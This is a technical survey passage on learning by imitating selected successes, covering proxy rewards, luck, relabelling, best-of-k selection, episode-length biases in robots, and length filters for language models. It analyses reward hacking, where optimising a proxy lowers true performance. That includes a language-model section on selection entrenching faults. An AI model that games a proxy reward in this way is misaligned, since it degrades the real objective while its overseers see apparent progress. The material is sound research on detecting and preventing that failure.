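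Measuring the distance by χ² puts a small penalty on dropping an action and a large one on taking up an action that the policy rarely tried. If a rare action has probability δ, a fixed χ² limit lets that probability grow to roughly √δ, while a fixed limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence lets it grow to roughly 1/log(1/δ). For δ = 0.0001, these are about 0.01 and 0.11, ignoring constant factors. By Bayes' rule, a learner that already succeeds in half its attempts can at most double the probability of any action in one round, because no action can succeed more than 100 per cent of the time. A rare solution therefore takes many rounds to become common, even if it is excellent.

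These results assume perfect copying. Russo bounds the damage from imperfect copying by √(MΔ/2), where Δ is the excess imitation loss per trajectory and M is the largest ratio, across states, between how often the selected successes visit a state and how often the new policy will. In a game of chance, successful trajectories pass through unusually lucky states, so M can be large. In text generation, adding the same token to the same text always gives the same next state, so M is 1. Even when M is 1, an excess loss of 0.02 over a whole answer allows an error of up to 10 percentage points, which is more than many real gains. Repeated rounds can also stall, because nothing forces the learner to keep trying actions that have become rare.

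### Selecting on a proxy

When E is a proxy, the covariance can have either sign, and the sign can change during training. In a hypothetical example, a model answers questions in one of three ways, and its developers keep the short answers.

| Kind of attempt | Share at the start | Chance of being short | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Guessing | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
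| Rambling | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

At the start, 26 per cent of answers are short and 50 per cent are correct. The chance of being short times the chance of being correct averages 0.154, and the product of the two averages is 0.130, so the covariance is 0.024. Dividing this by 0.26 gives a gain of 0.09 in the share of correct answers. Repeating the calculation with the new shares gives the next rounds. The last column shows what would happen if the developers kept correct answers instead.

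| Rounds of training | Careful | Guessing | Rambling | Short answers | Right answers | Right answers if selected on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.89 |

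Accuracy rises in the first round because the model starts out rambling half the time, and rambling is both the longest and the least accurate way to answer. Selecting short answers removes most of it. By the second round little rambling is left, so selection mainly changes the balance between guessing and careful reasoning. Guesses are three times as likely to be short, so the ratio of guesses to careful answers triples each round, from 1:4 to 3:4, 9:4, 27:4 and 81:4. The covariance falls from 0.024 to −0.025 after one round only because the mixture has changed, since each kind of answer is as short and as accurate as before. If training continues, accuracy approaches 40 per cent, which is lower than before training.

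The share of short answers must rise in every round, because selecting on E increases the rate of E by a variance, just as selecting on success increases the rate of success. A designer who tracks only the proxy will therefore see steady progress whatever happens to the true objective. Testing accuracy after the first round wouldn't reveal the problem either, because accuracy would have risen by nine points.

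Russo gives a formula for how much a proxy helps in one round, compared with selecting on true success:

gain with the proxy / gain with true success = √(action-influence for the proxy / action-influence for success) × correlation

The correlation is between P(E|a) and P(success|a) across the learner's actions. In the illustration, the action-influence is 0.80 for shortness and 0.44 for correctness, and the correlation is 0.31. The formula gives 0.42, which matches the ratio of the first-round gains, 0.09 to 0.22. A proxy that separates actions more sharply than the true goal can therefore speed up learning, if it ranks them in roughly the right order.

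This also limits a diagnostic that Russo proposes. Because the χ² distance between the old and new policies equals the relative gain, developers can measure improvement without collecting new attempts. With a proxy, however, the distance measures the gain in the proxy. In the illustration, the model settles into guessing while the distance moved in each round shrinks from 0.80 to 0.47, 0.19 and 0.06, which looks like healthy convergence.

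Russo applies the formula to *return thresholds*, a common way to turn a graded score into a pass or fail. The developers keep every trajectory whose return exceeds some level θ. A fixed threshold is a proxy because it ignores how far above or below θ each return fell. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the developers can avoid introducing a proxy by labeling each trajectory a success at random, with probability equal to its return. The success rate then equals the average return, and the guarantee applies.

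In Russo's example, the learner starts by pulling each of 100 arms equally often. One special arm nearly always pays close to 0.9. The other 99 pay 0.5 on average, but their payouts cluster near 0 and near 1. Suppose all 99 have the middle shape in his range. Then the special arm pays more than 0.8 about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the others. One round of selection at that threshold raises its share of pulls from 1 per cent to 3, whereas random labelling would raise it only to 1.8 per cent. But a threshold of 0.99 cuts its share to about 0.2 per cent, because the other arms' payouts vary more and exceed 0.99 about 6 per cent of the time, compared with just 1.5 per cent for the special arm.

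Some methods store only the K best episodes so far, so their threshold for keeping an episode rises during training. In a game of chance, that threshold may go from helpful to harmful without anyone changing a setting.

### Lucky trajectories

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, had already shown that copying attempts with high returns can fail in games of chance. They studied *return conditioning*, in which a model learns to predict the next action from the state and the return the attempt went on to achieve. At test time, developers specify a high return and let the model act. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer.

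Their simplest game has three actions, which appear equally often in the data. One always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose money on average. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time, but its average return is −2.5, so its losses must average −6. Among attempts that returned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took this gamble. A model that copies them has an average return of

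2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

although it could get 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the proportions in the data stay the same.

That result is consistent with Russo's guarantee, because Paster and colleagues compare the copied policy with the best possible one, while Russo compares it with the policy that produced the data. In this game, the original policy averages less than −0.5, so copying improves on it. Further rounds would bring more improvement if the learner collected new data each time. The safe action always returns 1 and the gamble does so half the time, so the gamble's share would fall from one third to one fifth and then one ninth, and the average return would rise to 0.30 and then 0.61.

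Copying can also make a learner worse in such games, but only when the selection rule is a proxy for the real objective. Suppose a safe action always pays 1 and a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and −5 otherwise. If the developers keep only attempts that return more than 5, every selected attempt is a gamble, and the learner ends up averaging −3.5. The rule discards returns of 1 and −5 alike, even though the difference between them matters to the real objective. Russo attributes the failures in the earlier work to this kind of mismatch between the success criterion and the real objective.

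Luck matters less when the true objective only distinguishes wins from losses. A move that wins 30 per cent of the time produces lucky wins, but half as many as a move that wins 60 per cent of the time. With enough attempts, the better move gains a larger share of the imitated trajectories, but with only a few, a lucky win can still mislead the learner.

Paster and colleagues also prove that a return-conditioned learner can consistently reach a target outcome only if the environment behaves the same way in attempts with that outcome as it does across all attempts. Selecting winning gamblers breaks this condition, because the selected attempts contain only favourable dice rolls. Their remedy, ESPER, has three steps.

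1. A network sorts trajectories into clusters. Its training makes the cluster useful for predicting the learner's actions and useless for predicting how the environment responds.
2. The program calculates the average return of each cluster.
3. The policy learns to choose actions from the state and this average, in place of the return of the individual attempt.

In the gambling game, a cluster might contain every attempt that took the same gamble, so a lucky win would get the label −2.5. ESPER reached the best possible average of 1.0 in this game, while return conditioning got −0.02. On the same scale, ESPER scored 0.99 at Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and return conditioning scored 0.80. At the puzzle game 2048, ESPER scored 0.81 and return conditioning 0.57. Each average comes from only three runs, but the differences are large compared with the variation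 between runs. ESPER also requires training an extra pair of networks against each other, and it works only if the clusters exclude luck.

### Successes at a different task

Hindsight relabelling, which treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another, can fail even when the outcome labels are accurate. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show that it first averages the learner's policies for all its goals, because the training data for one goal include attempts at the others. It then increases the probability of actions that tend to reach the goal in question. This second step can only help, but the averaging can undo earlier learning.

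For example, suppose a robot arm can push a block softly or hard. A soft push leaves the block at point A 60 per cent of the time and at point B otherwise, and a hard push reverses these odds. When told to reach A, the robot already pushes softly 90 per cent of the time, so it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. When told to reach B, it pushes hard 90 per cent of the time.

If the developers ask for A and B equally often, half of all pushes are soft. Of the attempts that ended at A, including those where the robot was told to reach B, 60 per cent were soft. A robot that copies these attempts pushes softly only 60 per cent of the time when told to reach A, and its success rate falls from 0.58 to 0.52, even though every example it copied ended at A.

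The counterexample from Eysenbach and colleagues also has a single state and two equally common tasks, but with a continuous range of actions. One round of copying lowers the average return by about 13 per cent. They prove that repeated rounds can keep making a policy worse in some environments. In one of their simulations, a learner moved around a small map with two goals, one requested nine times as often as the other. The learner became nearly optimal at reaching the common goal but not the rare one, because most of its data came from trips to the common one.

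Russo's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it compares the new policy with the mixture that produced the data. In the block example, that mixture pushes softly half the time and reaches A with probability 0.50. Copying raises this to 0.52, so the robot does worse only than the policy it had for goal A. If the developers ask for A every time and copy the attempts that reach it, no other goal's policy is mixed into the data, and success rises from 0.58 to 0.586.

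For learners with several goals, Eysenbach and colleagues propose training a second policy that imitates all the data without knowing the goal. Dividing the relabelled policy by this one cancels the averaging and leaves only the reweighting:

new policy for a goal ∝ old policy for that goal × relabelled policy / average policy

In the block example, the weights are 0.9 × 0.6/0.5 = 1.08 for a soft push and 0.1 × 0.4/0.5 = 0.08 for a hard one. The robot then pushes softly 93 per cent of the time, the same as after training on goal A alone.

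The correction made little difference on five standard tasks, where the median improvement was 3 per cent. When the researchers changed these tasks so that some actions were much more common than others, the correction improved the median by 149 per cent, and when they made some goals more common, the improvement was 62 per cent. Averaging does the most harm when different goals require different actions in the same states. It has no effect if the goals involve separate states, and it can help by pooling data if they require similar actions. So a method that does well on balanced benchmarks may do badly on a robot that gets one request far more often than the rest. The proof that the corrected method works requires discarding attempts whose probabilities under two goals differ too much. The researchers found this step unnecessary in practice and left it out of their experiments, so the proof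 doesn't strictly apply to those results.

### Keeping the best of several samples

Language-model developers often sample k answers to a question, score them and keep the one with the highest score. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives a condition for when this spreads a fault. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s has the fault. If η never falls as the score rises, the selected answer is at least as likely to be faulty as a random one, and increasing k never lowers that risk. If η never rises with the score, selection never raises the risk.

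This happens because the best of several scores tends to be higher than a single score. The covariance identity gives the size of the effect when E means "scored highest of k". If a random answer scores below s with probability F(s), and there are no ties, an answer with score s wins with probability F(s)ᵏ⁻¹, while answers win with probability 1/k on average. With k = 4, an answer at the 90th percentile wins 73 per cent of the time, so selection makes it 2.9 times as common. A median answer wins 12.5 per cent of the time and becomes half as common. The change in the fault rate is k times the covariance between F(s)ᵏ⁻¹ and η(s).

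The proposition doesn't cover cases in which η rises over some scores and falls over others, and these can be awkward. Return to the three kinds of answer, and suppose the score is brevity, with guesses always shortest and rambling always longest. The careful answers in the middle have the fewest errors. Keeping the shortest of k answers then gives the following accuracy:

| Answers sampled (k) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
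|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Increasing k, the number of answers sampled, has the same effect here as more rounds of training. With two or four answers, selection mainly avoids rambling, but with sixteen, at least one answer is usually a guess, and selection picks the guess.

Developers can check the condition before training by scoring a sample of answers, marking which ones have the fault, and seeing whether the fault rate rises with the score. A flat curve means that selecting by this score has little effect on the fault. Training on the selected answers may still do harm, since Africa and Mani found mostly flat curves in experiments where training changed the fault rate considerably.

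### Staying close to a trusted policy

The short-answer example went wrong only after the model had moved far from the policy under which shortness and correctness were correlated. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this idea. The definition starts from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true return than the base policy.

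This definition excludes rewards that never had anything to do with the goal. It allows a proxy to be very wrong in situations that the base policy never reaches, as most real proxies are. In the short-answer example, the correlation r is 0.31 at the start and −0.26 under the new policy after one round. The model is already getting worse after the second round, but by this definition it isn't hacking until after the third, when its accuracy falls below the original 50 per cent.

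The main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues limits how much harm a policy can do while it stays near the base policy. Measure each change in return in units of the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. Then, for any policy that takes only actions the base policy sometimes takes in the same states,

change in true return ≥ (1/r) × [ change in proxy return − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

Here χ² compares the two policies' *occupancy measures*, which describe how often each policy visits each state-action pair. This holds because the proxy can be split into a part that follows the true reward and an error uncorrelated with it. Under the base policy, the error has mean zero and variance 1 − r². A new policy can seek out states where the error is positive, but its average error cannot exceed √((1 − r²) × χ²). Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

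The short-answer example has a single state, so the occupancy measure is the share of each kind of answer. The next table compares the guaranteed and actual changes in accuracy, both measured from the start.

| Rounds of training | χ² from the starting policy | Guaranteed change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | +0.047 | +0.092 |
| 2 | 3.63 | +0.036 | +0.039 |
| 3 | 6.54 | −0.040 | −0.037 |
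| 4 | 8.07 | −0.086 | −0.077 |

The guarantee turns negative in the same round in which accuracy falls below its starting point. The table also shows why small steps don't keep the learner from getting worse. Each round moves the policy less than the one before, but the distance from the starting policy keeps growing.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore suggest maximising the proxy return minus a penalty for distance from the base policy:

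proxy return − λ√χ², where λ = (standard deviation of the proxy) × √(1 − r²)

In the short-answer example, λ is 0.22, and the best policy under this objective gives 46 per cent careful answers, 54 per cent guesses and no rambling. Its accuracy is 63 per cent, higher than in any round of copying short answers, and optimising the same objective further won't reduce it.

That calculation depends on knowing r. If the designer believed r was 0.9, λ would be only 0.10, and the best policy under the objective would guess every time, with an accuracy of 40 per cent. The method therefore still needs true scores for a sample of the base policy's attempts, so that the designer can estimate r.

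Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five environments, where training on the proxy alone always scored lower on the true reward than the base policy. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the true reward measured the patient's health and the proxy gave priority to the cost of insulin. The base policy scored −72.6 (in thousands), and unrestricted training on the proxy lowered this to −599. The χ² penalty on states and actions raised the score to −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. The penalty helped less in a simulated pandemic. The base policy scored −12.26, the best penalty reached −10.24 and training on the true reward reached −2.65, so the penalty achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. These scores use the best value of λ for each method, which the researchers identified using the true reward. Developers without the true reward would have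 to choose λ in some other way, though the occupancy penalties worked over a fairly wide range of values.

The effect of the penalty also depends on what it compares. Language model developers usually penalise differences in action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, this is equivalent to comparing occupancy measures, but in longer tasks small differences in action can add up. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks similar to the base policy at every step, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. In the insulin simulation, penalties on action probabilities produced no improvement over the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty of this kind can rule out reward hacking in general.

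Their own guarantee has limits too. It doesn't cover actions that the base policy never takes, so it cannot support a new solution that uses them, however good. It may also be too cautious. For any correlation between 0 and 1, they construct a task in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true return. Yet the guaranteed change in that task is never positive, so the penalty prevents harm without guaranteeing any benefit.

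*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* starts from the same definition but replaces the penalty with worst-case optimization. The designer still has to supply r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and the method looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable of all possible true rewards with that correlation.

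## What goes wrong when episode length decides in control tasks?

A long episode is a good sign when the task is to stay upright. In Hopper, a standard simulation of a one-legged robot, the episode ends when the robot falls, so an attempt that lasts 1,000 steps is usually better than one that lasts 50. In a maze, shorter attempts are usually better, because a learner that is still walking after 50 moves hasn't found the exit. A developer who keeps the longest or the shortest attempts therefore assumes something about whether episodes end in failure or success. The reward for each step can introduce the same assumption even when nobody selects attempts by length.

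### How the sign of a reward favours long or short episodes

Suppose a learner gets 0.1 for every step, and the episode ends when it reaches a goal or after 100 steps. Reaching the goal in 10 steps earns 1, while staying beside it until the step limit earns 10. A bonus for reaching the goal corrects this only if it is larger than 9. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the bonus would have to be larger than 99.

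A reward for progress can have the same fault. *ViStep-RL* (2026), which trains agents that act on images over many steps, notes that adding up a progress score at every step rewards the same progress repeatedly. If the agent completes a fifth of the task on step 5 and nothing afterwards, it will have received 0.2 forty-six times by step 50, for a total of 9.2. If the reward is the change in the score instead, the agent receives 0.2 only once.

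Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, to encourage speed. A learner that crashes on step 3 gets −3, and one that reaches the goal on step 20 gets −20, so crashing is better unless it carries an extra penalty, C, of more than 17. But a very large penalty can make waiting better than trying for the goal. If the learner still crashes in half of its attempts, trying for the goal gets −11.5 − C/2 on average. Waiting out a 50-step limit gets −50, which is better once C exceeds 77. Developers can avoid this by applying the same penalty when time runs out.

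### Survival bias and termination bias

A developer may never see these numbers if the system learns its own reward, as the adversarial methods do. Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the good trajectories rather than from the current policy. (Guo and colleagues define D the other way round.) Three formulas for turning D into a reward are common:

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
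|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Negative: log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| Neutral: log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three give more reward to steps that resemble the good trajectories. They differ in how their values compare with zero, the reward for every step after the episode ends. If all rewards are positive, ending the episode always means giving up reward, so the learner tends to keep it going, which is called *survival bias*. If all rewards are negative, ending the episode always avoids further negative reward, which produces *termination bias*.

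*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example of survival bias. An expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner takes the same route but goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The best possible discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the move to the goal and 0 for the move back. With the positive formula and γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The move back earns nothing, but it lets the learner collect the reward for the first move again.

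In Hopper, the same bias can be mistaken for success. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output D at 0.5, so every step earned the same reward and the learner got no information about the expert. The learner still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behaviour cloning. A good score on a survival task is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward reflects the demonstrations. Training with a constant reward is an easy way to check whether it does better than no information.

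The positive formula did much worse when a simulated robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. The learner failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations.

These experiments used an expert's demonstrations, but the bias comes from the formula, so it also applies when the demonstrations are the learner's own.

### Absorbing states and neutral rewards

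Kostrikov and colleagues learn a reward for what happens after an episode ends. They add an imaginary *absorbing state* to each episode, which the learner enters when the episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator scores this state like any other. If the expert finishes quickly and the learner takes longer, the absorbing state is more typical of the expert, so its reward rises and the learner has more incentive to finish. If the expert stays upright and the learner falls, the absorbing state's reward drops. With this correction, the learner quickly came to imitate the human demonstrations on the arm tasks.

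The correction causes a problem when episodes can end in more than one way. The program represents every absorbing state identically, so a crash and a success lead to the same state. If that state earns r per step, entering it is worth γr/(1 − γ), or 99r when γ = 0.99. This value can easily outweigh the rewards from the few steps that distinguish a good ending from a bad one. The correction also requires that developers be able to add the extra state to the environment.

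Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, recommend the neutral formula instead, which needs no extra state. They imagine a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for each expert action and −R for any other. Going round in a loop then produces a negative return, because each wrong step receives −R and the right step after it receives only R, slightly discounted. Crashing early is also worse than following the expert, because the final step receives −R when the expert's action would have received R.

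They tested the formulas in five grid worlds. In the first two, an attempt ends only when the learner reaches the goal, which is behind a locked door in the second world. In the other three, an attempt can also end in failure, when the learner opens the wrong one of four doors, opens a blue door before a red one, or touches lava. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Four doors | Red, then blue | Lava |
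|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative, with D fixed at 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Negative | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Learned absorbing state | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Neutral | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

The positive formula failed almost everywhere, and its episodes ran to the time limit. The constant negative reward solved the empty room without any information from the expert, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. It never opened the two doors in the right order, since opening the blue one alone ends the episode sooner. (For the four doors, the paper's text gives 25 per cent instead of 38, which is what one would expect from a learner that heads for the nearest door.)

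The evidence that the neutral formula works better than the trained negative one is weaker. Each figure comes from three training runs of 20 attempts, and the gaps are 4 to 12 points in the tasks with bad endings. Jena and colleagues also wrote their own version of the absorbing-state method with a different learning algorithm, which may explain some of its poor performance.

Even the neutral formula can favor short episodes early in training. Kostrikov and colleagues note that an untrained learner is easy to tell from an expert, so D is low and the early rewards are mostly negative. The learner may then learn to end its episodes before it learns anything else.

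This may explain the results in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang and Li, 2021), which compared reward formulas on six simulated control tasks. The positive formula scored at least 0.91 on all six, where 1 is about as good as the expert. In four of the tasks, the robot has to walk or hop, and losing its balance ends the episode. The negative formula scored almost zero on all four, and the neutral one scored almost zero on three and 0.32 on the other. All three formulas worked on the remaining two tasks, where episodes have a fixed length that the sign of the reward can't change.

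Wang and Li suggest that survival bias may be less widespread than thought. But these tasks could hardly have revealed it, because staying in the episode is either helpful or unavoidable in nearly all of them. Keeping the reward positive wasn't always enough, either. The formula e^D, which gives a reward between 1 and 2.7 per step, failed on a four-legged robot. Wang and Li attribute this to the fact that it rewards even steps that look nothing like the expert's with at least 1.

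### Scoring robots by time to completion

Some recent robot systems use time explicitly, in combination with a test of success. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, train a network on human demonstrations to predict how many steps remain before the robot reaches a given goal. If d is this prediction, the reward for a step is

r = d(before the step) − d(after the step)

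A movement that reduces the predicted number of steps, d, from 20 to 17 earns a reward of 3, and dropping the object might then raise d to 25, for a reward of −8. Loitering earns nothing, because the reward depends only on changes in d. The same network is also used to detect success, and an episode counts as successful once d falls below a very small number of steps. The other episodes end at a time limit or when a human operator stops them.

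In one experiment, three or four real robots practised pushing blocks to each other for about 20 hours, with one person supervising. Their success rate rose from about 62 per cent to 87 or 88. Policies trained on 20 per cent and on 80 per cent of the demonstrations had performed about equally well before practice, so more demonstrations would probably have helped much less than practice did. In another experiment, two robots learned to push a plastic banana, which neither the policy nor the reward network had been trained on. Their success rate rose from 63 to 85 per cent in about eight hours.

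However, using one network for both the reward and the success test leaves no independent check. If the network mistakes a failure for a nearly finished task, the robot collects the reward and passes the test. Ghasemipour and colleagues found a related problem when a simulated robot had to insert a peg into a socket. The cameras couldn't show whether the peg was all the way in, so the researchers added a small reward for true success. They also found that success rates could peak and then fall as training continued. They suspect over-optimisation of the reward but leave the cause open.

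Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, keep the success judgment separate from the prediction of time. They label each episode as a success or a failure, and the reward is

- 0 on the last step of a successful episode
- −C on the last step of a failed one
- −1 on every other step

C must be large enough that every failure scores below every success. *LM-X* (2026), a later robot model, uses the same formula and bases C on the longest successful episode for the task. If successes take up to 400 steps, a penalty of 400 puts even an instant failure below the slowest success. But a quick failure still scores higher than a slow one, whatever the value of C.

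Amin and colleagues train a value network to predict these returns, which are scaled separately for each task so that slow tasks aren't rated worse just for taking longer. They use it to mark which actions led to better results than expected. The policy trains on all the data with these marks as an extra input, and at test time it receives the mark for a good action. On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, the method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Both figures matter because a robot could raise its successes per hour by failing quickly and starting again. The training also included human corrections, so the gains don't show how much the time-based reward contributed.

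*Z-1* (2026), a system for simulated household tasks, reduces the reward for a success according to how long it took and leaves the reward for failures unchanged. This can cause a problem when every attempt in a group succeeds. Suppose four successes earn 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. GRPO normally compares each reward with the group average, which gives the two slower attempts negative weights, so training makes them less likely even though they worked. For such groups, *Z-1* subtracts the lowest reward instead, which gives weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.

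On a task of moving an object from a stove to a counter, both versions did better than a reward that ignored time. Penalising slow successes made the episodes much shorter, but the success rate rose more slowly than with the non-negative weights. This is only one task, but the result makes sense, because a learner that succeeds only occasionally needs to repeat whatever works, including the slow attempts.

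### When can developers keep the shortest successes?

Length is an appealing way to choose among successful attempts. Libardi, Dittert and De Fabritiis (2021), in *Guided Exploration with Proximal Policy Optimization using a Single Demonstration*, replay a learner's successes at random and suggest that sampling them by length might be better. Preferring the shortest is sound if the success test is reliable, speed has no hidden drawbacks and luck has little effect.

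An unreliable test does more damage when developers also select for speed, because false successes are often short. In Jena and colleagues' task with the red and blue doors, a test that only checks whether the blue door is open would accept attempts that skipped the red one, and these would be among the shortest. Suppose a test accepts 40 real successes that took at least 20 steps each and 3 false ones that took 5 steps each. The false ones are 7 per cent of the accepted attempts but 30 per cent of the ten shortest.

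Speed can also cause problems that even an accurate test doesn't record. A robot that slams the filter holder into an espresso machine may save a second and still make good coffee, while wearing out the machine. Amin and colleagues count spilling the coffee or dropping the filter holder as a failure, which covers two of the most likely problems caused by rushing. Developers have to anticipate such problems, or limit the robot's speed and force directly.

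Finally, the shortest success may have been lucky. Suppose one path through a maze runs along the edge of a pit and takes 10 moves, but the learner falls in 40 per cent of the time. A detour takes 16 moves and always works. A learner that takes each path half the time succeeds in 80 per cent of its attempts. If it copies all its successes, it takes the detour more often and its success rate rises to 85 per cent. If it copies only the shortest ones, it always takes the path along the edge and its success rate falls to 60 per cent.

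## What goes wrong when answer length decides in language models?

Language models tend to write more when they get a question wrong. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues measured this in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 3,204 tokens for its right answers and 10,436 for its wrong ones. The gap can be tiny where answers are brief. On multiple-choice science questions, Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged 383 tokens when it was right and 406 when it was wrong. A developer has two reasons to train a model on short answers, because they tend to be right more often and they take less compute to produce.

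Averages like these mix easy and hard questions, so the pattern within each group can be the opposite of the overall one. In the hypothetical table below, a model gives 100 answers to easy questions and 100 to hard ones.

| | Short answers that are right | Long answers that are right | All answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 72 of 90 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 81 of 100 |
| Hard questions | 2 of 10 (20%) | 36 of 90 (40%) | 38 of 100 |
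| All questions | 74 of 100 (74%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 119 of 200 |

Short answers are right far more often than long ones overall, but long answers are right more often when easy and hard questions are considered separately. If training made every answer short, and short answers stayed as accurate as before on each kind of question, overall accuracy would fall from about 60 per cent to 50.

To remove the effect of difficulty, *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) sampled ten answers to each question and ranked them by length. It tested two small reasoning models on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The most accurate answers were the shortest in one of the four combinations of model and problem set, the second shortest in two, and the fourth shortest in the last. *Sample More to Think Less* (Shrivastava,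 Awadallah and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison on the 2025 AIME, an American school maths competition. Longer answers were more likely to be wrong on 72 per cent of the questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

So the reversal in the table isn't typical of these models. For a given question, fairly short answers are right more often, but their shortness may not be the reason. A model that is stuck may try one approach after another, or repeat itself until it reaches the length limit. Su and colleagues stopped every answer at about 8,000 tokens, and an answer cut off at such a limit counts as both long and wrong. Teaching a model to stop sooner would make these answers shorter but not correct.

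Comparing lengths across questions is even riskier. Of the two models Su and colleagues tested, one averaged 1,691 tokens on the MATH questions that both always answered correctly and 2,833 on those that only it always answered correctly. A filter that kept the shortest answers in a batch would tend to drop the second group, although every answer in it was correct. Answers to questions that a model never solved varied widely in length. Some were short, apparently because the model failed to detect how hard the question was, which Su and colleagues call *underthinking*.

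### Training on the shorter answer

Su and colleagues then trained the same models to prefer short answers. Each model wrote two answers to every training question, and training made the shorter one more likely relative to the longer one, whether or not either was right, so no answer key was needed. Average length fell by about 30 to 60 per cent. They report that accuracy fluctuated during training without degrading significantly, so there may still have been a small loss.

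Most of the reduction in length came from wrong answers, which were much longer to begin with. Wrong answers also shrank much faster than right ones on GSM8K, while the two rates were similar on MATH. Right answers became 10 to 25 per cent shorter. We would expect this pattern from a model that stops sooner on questions it would have failed anyway. Such a model uses less compute, but there is little reason to expect it to solve more problems.

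Shrivastava and colleagues combine length with a test of correctness. Their method, Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO), is a variant of GRPO.

1. The model samples G answers to a question.
2. The program keeps the k shortest and gives the rest a weight of zero.
3. It applies GRPO to the kept answers alone, comparing each reward with their average and dividing the difference by their standard deviation.

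Suppose the program keeps the four shortest of eight answers, and three of the four are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each right answer gets a weight of 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. The four long answers have no effect. Short failures therefore count against the model, whereas the designer in the pit maze used them as demonstrations. But if the four shortest answers to a hard question are all wrong, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing from a longer answer that solved it. (The experiments used a more complicated reward, which also took length and repetition into account.)

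Shrivastava and colleagues started from Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model. Ordinary GRPO raised its accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 64.2 to 72.4 per cent and its average answer length from 10,900 to 14,800 tokens. Keeping only the shortest 4 of 24 sampled answers gave 70.3 per cent with 13,000 tokens. They report this as a 46 per cent cut in excess length, the length GRPO had added, but the full answers were only 12 per cent shorter than GRPO's. Across five benchmarks, the same setting averaged 72.3 per cent accuracy, against 72.1 for GRPO. Sampling many answers was essential, because keeping 6 of 8 hardly changed the length.

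None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, but the 2025 AIME has only 30 questions, so a significance test on it can easily miss a real loss. All nine versions of GFPO scored 1.6 to 3.9 points below GRPO on that exam. That may mean a small loss on difficult maths, though one lucky training run for GRPO would produce the same pattern.

An adaptive version estimates each question's difficulty from the average reward of its sampled answers. Out of 16 answers, it keeps the shortest 4 for the easiest quarter of questions, 6 for the next quarter and 8 for the rest. When the AIME questions were split into four groups by difficulty, the adaptive version scored 27 per cent on the hardest group, compared with 26.6 for GRPO. It lost some accuracy on the second-hardest group, where a version that keeps the shortest 8 of 24 answers matched GRPO at 73.4 per cent.

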